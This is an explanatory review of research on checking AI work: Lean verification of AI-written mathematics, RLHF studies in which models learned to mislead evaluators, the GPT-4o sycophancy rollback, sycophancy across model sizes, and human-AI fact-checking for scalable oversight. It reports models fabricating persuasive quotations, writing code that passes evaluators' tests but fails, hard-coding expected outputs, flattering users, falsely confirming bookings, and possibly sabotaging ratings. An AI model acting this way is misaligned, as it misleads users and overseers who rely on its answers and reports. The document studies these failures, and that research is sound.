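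Definitions can go wrong in the same way. A congruent number is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a Lean file that defined the property of being a congruent number as "True", which would make every number congruent. The file compiled without errors. These examples come from research on automatic translation into Lean, not from the October manuscripts, but readers of those manuscripts have to look for the same kinds of error. An expert may need a few minutes to check the statement of a well-known theorem, and longer when the statement depends on hundreds of new definitions.

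People sometimes disagree about which question they meant to ask, and a proof checker cannot settle that disagreement. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The claimed result is that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. Liu points out that the proof is for a fluid with an external force acting on it, and says that this is not the Millennium Problem, one of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes the proof as a solution to the Millennium Problem.

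### Choosing what to work on

Mathematicians who build a proof together with an AI system care more about the method than people who only want to know whether a theorem is true. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, studied more than 6,000 saved changes in the histories of nine large Lean projects that people had written together. At each point, they gave an AI agent the project as it then stood, told it to take the next step, and compared its choice with what people had done. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, all older than the model behind the October manuscripts.

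In Lean, the keyword "sorry" marks a gap in a proof. Of the existing definitions that people changed, 19% contained a "sorry", compared with 59% to 92% of those the agents changed. People often leave a gap on purpose, because the step depends on a result nobody has formalized yet or on a decision about how to structure the argument. The agents treated a gap as a request to fill it. They also avoided the densely connected middle of a proof and almost never deleted anything. People were 8 to 86 times as likely as the agents to remove a definition.

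These results count somewhat against the optimist in the forum discussion. Models that could write formal mathematics interpreted a vague request in a way that the human collaborators mostly didn't share. But Gyevnár and DeDeo allow that this was arguably a reasonable reading of such a minimal instruction, and a clearer instruction might have removed much of the difference. The comparison also records what people did themselves, not necessarily what they would have wanted an assistant to do. For example, someone who enjoys planning a proof may be glad to have a machine fill the gaps.

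### Checking the proof

Even a correct Lean proof of the right statement doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², but ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The successful check showed that the claim was true, but not that the original argument was correct.

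This can happen whenever a model keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks whether the code proves the theorem, but not whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the code can pass only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result has, whereas the code needs five, so the code's estimate is weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the code certifies the theorem but not the paper's proof, and a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper or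 reuse one of its lemmas has to check it in the ordinary way.

ChatGPT helped with the comparison, which Bastounis and colleagues call "delicate and highly time consuming" when done carefully by hand. When they named a lemma or a bound and asked for discrepancies, it described them after about three minutes. The optimist expected AI to give this sort of help with supervision, although here people decided which passages to ask about.

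Corrections to the October manuscripts began within a day. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking program that Liu's group helped develop, found mistakes in eleven of the preprints. In OSVerify, one AI agent flags possible errors and another tests whether they are real. The program checks ordinary written proofs, so it can be used where there is no Lean code. Because Liu has an interest in the program's success, an independent test would be more convincing.

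Other mathematicians have mixed opinions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean verification, and he wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, noticed that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

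Several readers could not follow the papers at all. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. In *What the Machine Invented* (2026), Xie went through 38 of the 372 families to extract lemmas and methods that others might reuse, partly so that readers would not have to reconstruct every argument first. Xie does not certify the proofs.

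These reactions fit the distinction Terry and colleagues draw between verifying a result and understanding it. A Lean check can verify a result that nobody understands. Many mathematicians also want to understand it, because they use the ideas in one proof to find the next. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics objected to the release, defending a science that "centres human understanding", and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

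### Tasks without a proof checker

Mathematics is unusually favorable to the user because she can often state the question precisely in a few lines, a program she trusts can check the answer, and a proof changes nothing before someone checks it. Few other tasks have all three advantages. She can test a to-do app, but tests cover only some of the ways people will use it, and no program can decide whether arbitrary code is correct. A plan for a company or a patient has no formal definition of success, and people may learn only years later whether it was a good one. An agent that moves money or deletes files has already changed something before anybody checks its work.

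Even in mathematics, formal checking doesn't help outsiders who can't see the work. On October 26, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics and part of another Millennium Problem. It did not publish the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Until then, other mathematicians can't examine the statement or the argument.

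Developers could extend the method to some software by writing formal requirements and having the model prove that its code meets them. The user would then read the requirements instead of the code. This might be manageable for a to-do app, with requirements such as "an item stays on the list until somebody deletes it" and "no user can see another user's list." For an agent with access to a company's accounts, the requirements would have to rule out every harmful action, including charging the wrong card, so the people writing them would have to anticipate each one.

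## Models trained on human approval that became more convincing but not more correct

When no program can check an answer, developers often ask people whether it looks right. People approve some wrong answers, so a model can raise its score by producing more answers like these. AI safety researchers had long predicted this. But in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write that earlier experiments on misleading models had mostly induced the behavior on purpose, for example with malicious training data or rewards designed for the model to exploit. They wanted to know whether it would also appear in ordinary RLHF.

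One study trained two small models of about seven billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. After the training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose.

### The true reward, the human reward and the training reward

Wen and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing three rewards. The true reward, R\*, measures what the developers want, such as a program that works. The human reward, R_human, is a person's judgment made in limited time. Asking a person to judge every answer during training would be too expensive, so developers use an automatic substitute, R_train, usually a reward model.

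Suppose the task is to write a program that finds the largest number in a list. The training reward is 1 if the program gives the right answer for two lists, (1, 3, 2) and (4). A person with ten minutes to judge the program glances at the code and tries a couple of similar lists.

| Program | R\* | R_human | R_train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with the first number and replaces it whenever a larger one appears | 1 | 1 | 1 |
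| Starts with zero and replaces it whenever a larger one appears | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains the answers to the two test lists and nothing else | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second program is wrong for a list of negative numbers, such as (−5, −2), where it answers zero. Training can't distinguish these programs, because all three get full marks. The third does little damage, since anyone who reads it will reject it. The second is more dangerous because the person approves it too. Wen and colleagues measured how often this happened with the false positive rate, the probability that a person approves an answer given that it is wrong:

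P(R_human = 1 | R\* = 0)

### What happened to the evaluators

The question-answering model was a version of Llama 2. It read passages from the QuALITY dataset, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, then chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had answered each question to establish the right answer. Wen and colleagues trained the model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The other, more general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two chatbots.

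The programming model was a version of DeepSeek-Coder, and the problems it was given came from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model. A pilot study showed that evaluators mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

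Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
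|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. Carelessness does not explain this, because they used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF. On the programs, they took slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds on average instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people do not explain the result either.

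RLHF changed the models' answers in ways that explain why they became more convincing. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to spot. Afterward it stuck to its choice. It also made up evidence more persuasively than before. In an argument about open-access journals, it made up a quotation with figures for the gains to the British and American economies, and the evaluator gave those figures as a reason for agreeing. The programming model's code became harder to read, so evaluators had to depend on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

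A model can become more convincing without becoming more correct even if it has no hidden goal. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a trigger, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with RLHF. One possible reason is that the RLHF models didn't internally represent their wrong answers as wrong, so the detector had nothing to find.

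### The signal and the setup

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report training the same models on the true reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the original training reward. Both versions started from the same model, so the difference came from the reward rather than from capability.

For the question-answering model, however, part of the explanation is that the true reward depended only on the chosen answer, so nothing in training improved the arguments. These arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure, which counted as not approving. The programming result is better evidence because its evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts more closely.

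Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously criticize the original result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in the code that the reward models in the question-answering experiments were never given the passage. With only the question, two answers and an argument, a reward model can't tell which answer is right, so it can reward only how the argument sounds. The model in training was given the passage, but the code cut it off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

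They then gave both models the full passage, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1, that can take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and told it that a fact checker would mark each quotation as genuine or not. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and had no human evaluators, so they did not show that people would have caught the remaining errors. The cause of the improvement is also not entirely clear. When they used the shortened passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They found a milder fault in the programming experiment, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human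 feedback can reward misleading answers, but think the original experiment greatly overstates how much it does so in practice.

The original team replied that such shortening is common in popular training software. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a person who has no time to check a long document. That is reasonable, but the paper presented the setup as standard RLHF and didn't mention the choice. Its question-answering results are therefore poor evidence of how well-run training turns out.

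These results may be better evidence about a judge who can't check the answer, which is the usual position of someone overseeing a superhuman system. The missing passage accidentally puts the reward model in that position. But a superhuman system would have more knowledge than its judge, whereas the model here had nearly as little information as the reward model and could do little except make its guesses sound convincing. The informative experiment would give the full passage to the model but not to the judge. Chandna and colleagues gave it to both or to neither. If accuracy still rose when only the model had the passage, perhaps because true arguments are easier to make convincing, there would be less reason to worry about weak judges of strong systems.

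*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some independent support for the original claim. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related problem appeared in a commercial product soon afterward. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing the update. The updated model's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

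OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including some for whether an answer is correct or safe and others for whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

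An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the honest reply's combined score is higher by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the weights become 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply's score is higher by 0.2, so training now favors flattery even though neither signal has changed.

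In OpenAI's checks before the release, the model did well on the standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the training, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in both.

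OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions and then restored an earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavior problems block a release even when user trials looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. It says GPT-5 gives over two-thirds fewer sycophantic replies than earlier versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*.

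OpenAI's account is candid, but it is an early assessment by the company itself, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. The feedback also came from a different kind of rater. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators to be accurate, whereas ChatGPT users rate replies about their own plans and quarrels and may enjoy hearing that they are right. Chandna and colleagues consider this difference important and regard training on users' feedback as the case where the danger has already appeared in practice. In one experiment with such training, models learned to recognize from small cues which users would accept a false report, such as confirmation of a booking the model had never made, and behaved differently with other users.

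Paid raters have a milder form of the same weakness. In a 2023 study of sycophancy, Anthropic analyzed its own preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The study also found that people sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with them over a correct one, according to El País' *Cuando la IA te da siempre la razón*.

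### Whether more capable models are less sycophantic

Most tests of sycophancy measure how often a model gives up a correct answer to a factual question when presented with a wrong opinion. By this measure, larger models within a family usually do better. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that the rate fell with size, and *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that resistance grew with size across five Qwen models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. On medical questions, *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that sycophancy clearly declined with size in the Qwen 3 family, up to 235 billion parameters. The decline was weaker in Llama 3, whose models with 8 and 70 billion parameters remained more sycophantic than Qwen models of similar size.

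Small models may give in partly because they don't know the answer. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separated these cases from those where a model knew the answer but gave in anyway. Lack of knowledge caused most of the Llama model's failures but not most of the Qwen model's, and the GPT model's failures were a mix of both kinds. More knowledge would therefore prevent only some of these failures.

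Comparisons between generations are less encouraging. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 62.1% to 91.9%, but the two models' sycophancy scores were nearly the same, at 1.43 and 1.42. In the intervening 2.5 generation, the larger Gemini model was more sycophantic than the smaller one. Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026) describes a broader test by Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford University. They took 50 widely cited quirks of language models and tried the original prompts on 20 models released since mid-2024. Nearly half of the quirks had practically vanished, after about 16 months on average, but three had become stronger, including sycophancy.

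Another comparison provides only weak evidence in the same direction. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave up correct answers under pressure 18.0% of the time, compared with 13.0% for GPT-4.1. However, GPT-4.1 was already so inclined to call statements true that it had little room to become more agreeable. Across all six models in the study, there was no clear relationship.

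Some sycophancy may require ability. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave models 100 hard arithmetic problems with wrong hints. GPT-3.5 never adopted the hint, while GPT-5.1 did so eight times, although it solved far more of the problems. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 adopted the hint 24% to 32% of the time, so it was not generally better at resisting wrong hints. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), which appears to describe the same runs, suggests that a model needs skill to construct a plausible argument for a wrong answer. This explanation doesn't fit the paper's description of the eight failures well, because GPT-5.1 worked out the correct answer, noted that the hint was wrong and then gave the hint as its answer, which doesn't require a plausible argument.

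When larger models do give in, their errors may also be harder to notice. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* found that these models tended to become more confident even as they abandoned a correct answer. If the wording of the answer conveys that confidence, users will encounter fewer errors but have less warning of each one.

Tests with a single question miss much of the problem. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3, in conversations of several turns, and 94% of the failures it recorded came after the first reply. A standing instruction to stick to the facts made every model less sycophantic but most of them more paternalistic. Without this instruction, Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic model but also the most paternalistic, failing 26.4% of the conversations designed to detect paternalism.

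This suggests that the developer's choices influence sycophancy at least as much as the model's capability does. Larger models within a family are less sycophantic, but one company's models went generations without improving, while another company claims a large improvement after making the problem a priority. Even so, Bulgarian National Television's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* reports that Google's newest Gemini model falls short of the company's own target for a well-balanced system. Unlike Wen and colleagues' experiment, none of these tests measured how many wrong answers people approve. A model could resist wrong opinions very well and still make its remaining errors more persuasive. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to repeat the human part of the experiment with a series of larger models.

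### Replacing human approval or asking for it differently

Many safety researchers think these cases confirm an old warning. Wen and colleagues remark that a method meant to control AI might deceive people into believing they are in control, citing a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF. The safety researchers propose that developers stop relying on unaided approval. Other AI systems could criticize an answer, break the task into parts or write tests before a person decides.

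HCI researchers can argue that the evaluators were easy to fool because the experimenters gave them only three minutes. A passage of nearly 4,000 words takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The people who established the right answers had no time limit, so the questions were not beyond human ability.

The payments also shaped the verdicts. When judging programs, an evaluator earned $2 for saying she was unsure, $2 for being wrong with 75% confidence, and $4 for being right with 75% confidence, so she lost nothing by guessing. Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage people from choosing the middle option, and they warn that the confidence ratings are not true probabilities. The same rules applied before and after RLHF, so they don't explain why errors increased. But they show that a rating depends partly on the rating form and the payment, as HCI researchers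 have long said.

The GPT-4o update also supports the HCI critique. A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply at that moment. They might judge the advice differently a week later, after acting on it, but the rating wouldn't reflect that. The same defect would affect any approvals that developers turn into training data, including those that tired users of coding agents click through. The best warning about the update came from expert testers who had used the model for a while and felt that something was wrong, which is close to how HCI researchers evaluate a product.

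I expect that better questions, more time and a way to check quotations would prevent many of the errors with the systems in these studies. Researchers could test this by showing the same wrong answers to evaluators who have three minutes, fifteen minutes or no limit. If more time brought the false positive rate back to its level before RLHF, the deadline would explain most of the increase. If the rate stayed high, the model would have learned to mislead even careful readers.

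The two readings lead to different conclusions when no amount of time would help the judges. A patient reader can find the answer in a QuALITY passage, but even the best experts may be unable to tell a good plan for a new drug or a company's strategy from one that only looks good. A clearer form wouldn't give them the missing knowledge. The failure therefore depends less on the system's capability than on how far the task exceeds what the judges can check. But for superhuman systems, that gap is large almost by definition, unless the judges get help.

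This case is a problem for the safety researchers' reply that HCI's complaints are only about ordinary products. The mechanism they fear most here, a system that learns to look good, starts with a person answering a badly posed question. However, wrong answers about a short story are far from a loss of control, and these experiments don't show that the same mechanism would lead to one.

### Automatic checks and AI judges

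Developers can avoid evaluators' weaknesses by leaving evaluators out of training and instead rewarding a program for passing tests or an answer for matching a known solution. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that this is not enough by itself. The reward was an automatic check with two tests, but those tests imitated what hurried people do, so the model learned to get programs past hurried people, even when they used tests it had never seen. The true reward was also an automatic check, but it worked much better because the people who wrote its 34 tests per problem had taken their time.

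Automatic checking therefore shifts some of the risk of human error from raters to whoever writes the check. This is often an improvement, because a developer can spend a week on a set of tests and use it for millions of answers, while a rater has a few minutes for each. But a single oversight in the tests can affect every answer. A model trained against them can learn to exploit any gap that raises its score, as when models learn to hard-code the expected output.

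In mathematics, checking only the final answer can reward a model that reaches the right number by invalid reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) first used experts to look for such cases, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the same task. The AI judge agreed well with the experts, scoring an F1 of 0.90. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that were really flawed with the share of flawed cases that were flagged. A perfect judge scores 1.) This kind of judge doesn't get tired and can read a long passage or proof in seconds.

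An AI judge can still inherit human preferences. A reward model is a simple AI judge, and the general reward model that Wen and colleagues used was trained on 38,716 human comparisons. If people prefer confident answers, a judge trained on their choices is likely to score those answers higher. Developers can instead give an AI judge written principles, so that rushed human ratings don't affect the training signal, but people still have to write the principles and check whether the judge applies them correctly.

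However, the corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues shows that a signal derived from human preferences need not lead to bluffing. Their reward model had also learned from such preferences, and once its input included the passage, using it to train the other model made that model more accurate. The information given to the judge mattered a great deal, and developers can often change it.

They can do so only while someone knows what the judge needs to see. The score of 0.90 depended on experts marking part of the mathematics themselves. For work that no expert can mark, developers would have to assume that the judge is as reliable as it was on easier material, even though training rewards the model for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

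## Fact-checkers and debate judges who know less than the AI

Developers can keep a person as the judge, instead of an AI, and give her more help. This is scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls amplified oversight because "scalable" can also refer to checking very many outputs. One form of help is a second AI that argues against the one being judged.

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that machine learning researchers could not develop such methods on their own. If people answered every question about their values reliably, only the engineering would be uncertain. But people are biased, lack knowledge and have limited time to think. Different ways of asking a question also bring out different biases. "Do you prefer A or B?" may get a worse answer than "Do you prefer A or B in light of this argument?" Testing this requires experiments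 on people, which most AI safety researchers are not trained to run.

Irving and Askell expected the problem to grow as systems improved, because a more advanced system could give plausible answers with errors that nobody notices. Wen and colleagues later looked for this effect, which need not involve deliberate deception. Irving and Askell also saw no reason to wait for better AI, since people could play the part of the machines. HCI researchers have long used a similar method, the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a hidden person operates a system that users believe is automatic.

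Irving has continued to make this case. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, describes supervising AI agents as a formidable challenge because of the pace, scale and opacity of their actions. Some safety researchers have been asking the HCI field for help since before ChatGPT existed. The value of that help depends on what people can still contribute when the AI is better than they are.

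### Dividing the work between people and an AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied a task that the AI already did better than people. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might be that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three specially trained raters had judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the study treated the majority verdict as correct.

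The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They defined its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs gave the verdict "accurate", the final verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 61%.

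The human raters were 475 people from the recruitment site Prolific, who were not selected for fact-checking skill. On average they judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly. A majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, according to the main text, although an appendix gives 84.7%. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, so a developer who had to choose between them would choose the AI.

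But the AI's mistakes were concentrated where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of its runs agreed, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. When Jain and colleagues used the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. HCI researchers call it complementarity when people and an AI together do better than either alone.

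The 62% cutoff came from the same sentences used to measure the result, which tends to make the result look better than it is. Other cutoffs below 74% also gave an improvement, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%, but a new set of sentences would have been a fairer test.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it found hardest. It was unclear that it could, since its verdicts on those sentences were worse than people's own. They formed ten groups of about 72 raters from the same pool and spread people from the first experiment evenly among them. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups on the 280 hard sentences.

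| What the raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The figure of 45% follows from the others in its row, given that the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences.)

Raters who saw everything did very well when the AI was right but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The losses from this overreliance nearly canceled out the gains. Raters who saw only search results and quotations gained less when the AI was right but did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Only this display significantly improved overall accuracy.

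Jain and colleagues think the quotations worked because they made raters reason for themselves. Raters who read three quotations still have to decide whether they support the sentence, whereas raters who read a verdict and an explanation can simply agree. The AI's conclusions were also least reliable on these sentences, which were sent to people because the AI's confidence was low. Its searches could still find a useful page even when it drew the wrong conclusion from it.

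Showing the confidence score didn't prevent overreliance. The score was low for all of these sentences, and raters had been told that it was roughly the chance that the AI's information led to the right verdict. Yet raters who saw only the verdict and the score did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Showing the verdict alone had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The screen also showed several warnings that the AI could be misleading. In a separate experiment, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for being at least 80% accurate, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still overrelied on it.

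One group saw two outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters didn't overrely on the AI, but they scored only 64.9%, no better than unaided raters. They had twice as much to read as any other group and may have ignored most of it. The model also hadn't been trained to argue for both sides.

To test how accurate the whole system could be with the best display, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations and took a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

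### How practice changed the results

To get enough ratings, Jain and colleagues let people from the earlier experiments take part again. They acknowledge that practice, as well as the evidence, may have contributed to the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%.

A third round of experiments shows how much practice could matter. By then, the pool of raters had done more fact-checking, for this study and for other teams. Unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. The combined system reached 90.3% when people judged the 280 hard sentences without help and 90.5% when they saw the evidence. The gain from evidence was two points in a comparison with newer raters but only 0.2 points, too small to be meaningful, in a comparison with equally practiced ones.

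The raters had probably learned to do for themselves what the assistant did for less practiced people. On the hard sentences, the accuracy of individuals working unaided had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly above what the earlier group had achieved with the quotations. The full display, including verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Because the verdicts were wrong four times in ten, deferring to them reduces accuracy more for better raters.

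Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a "moving target" and that designers must keep adapting the assistance to the people who use it. The raters' progress does not refute Bainbridge's warning that operators lose their skills when a machine takes over. These raters improved by checking sentences, but in the combined system the AI would handle 85% of the sentences and people would see only the hardest. Nobody has tested whether the raters would stay as good after a year of working this way.

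### When people have no advantage left

The gain from combining people and AI follows a simple formula. Let s be the share of items that go to people, h the people's accuracy on those items and a the AI's accuracy on the same items. Then:

combined accuracy = AI's overall accuracy + s × (h − a)

In the first experiment, s was 280/1,918, or 14.6%. On those sentences, people scored 71.3% and the AI scored 60.5%, a difference of 10.8 points. The gain was therefore 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, which raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. With evidence and more practiced raters, the difference grew to 24 points and the gain to 3.5 points, giving 91.2%, which matches the reported 91.3% apart from rounding.

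Better interfaces and training raise h, while progress in AI raises a. The next table shows what would happen if only the AI improved, with the share of sentences and human accuracy unchanged from the first experiment.

| AI's accuracy on the sentences sent to people | People's advantage | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60.5% (measured) | 10.8 points | +1.6 points |
| 66% | 5.3 points | +0.8 points |
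| 71.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −8.7 points | −1.3 points |
| 95% | −23.7 points | −3.5 points |

Sending sentences to people stops helping once their advantage over the AI reaches zero, and it lowers overall accuracy once the AI does better than they do. A better interface can delay this point, for example by raising people's score from 71.3% to 84.5%, but the AI may be able to learn from the same evidence that helps them. The share of hard cases is also likely to shrink. If only 2% of sentences went to people, an advantage of 10.8 points would add 0.2 points overall.

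Developers could respond by looking for other kinds of items on which people still do better than the AI, as Jain and colleagues recommend for AI raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. But there are no such items if a system outperforms the best human experts at every part of a task.

Research on human-AI teams in other fields has found similar results. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled earlier experiments and found that such teams often do worse than the better of the two partners alone. Teams are more likely to succeed when the people are better than the AI, or when the AI does only part of the task. This fits the experiment with quotations, in which the AI did the searching and the raters did the judging. People have more difficulty adding value when the AI is the better partner. For example, OpenAI's CriticGPT,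 a model that finds bugs in other models' code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

Jain and colleagues nevertheless call amplified oversight "fundamentally an HCI problem". Their experiment on displays is good evidence for part of this claim. The AI, the sentences and the pool of raters stayed the same, and changing the display determined whether the AI's mistakes misled the raters. An engineer who assumed that more information is always better would have chosen one of the worst displays. But interface design could help only because the AI's confidence was a good guide to where people could contribute, which is a property of the model.

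The study also predicts that people will remain necessary after AI raters become better overall, for reasons the formula leaves out. One is that people are the source of information about what people want, although a critic of the study replies that a capable system could predict their answers instead of asking. Another is that an AI rater might sabotage the ratings, in which case its high score on past items would be weak evidence that it will rate the next one accurately.

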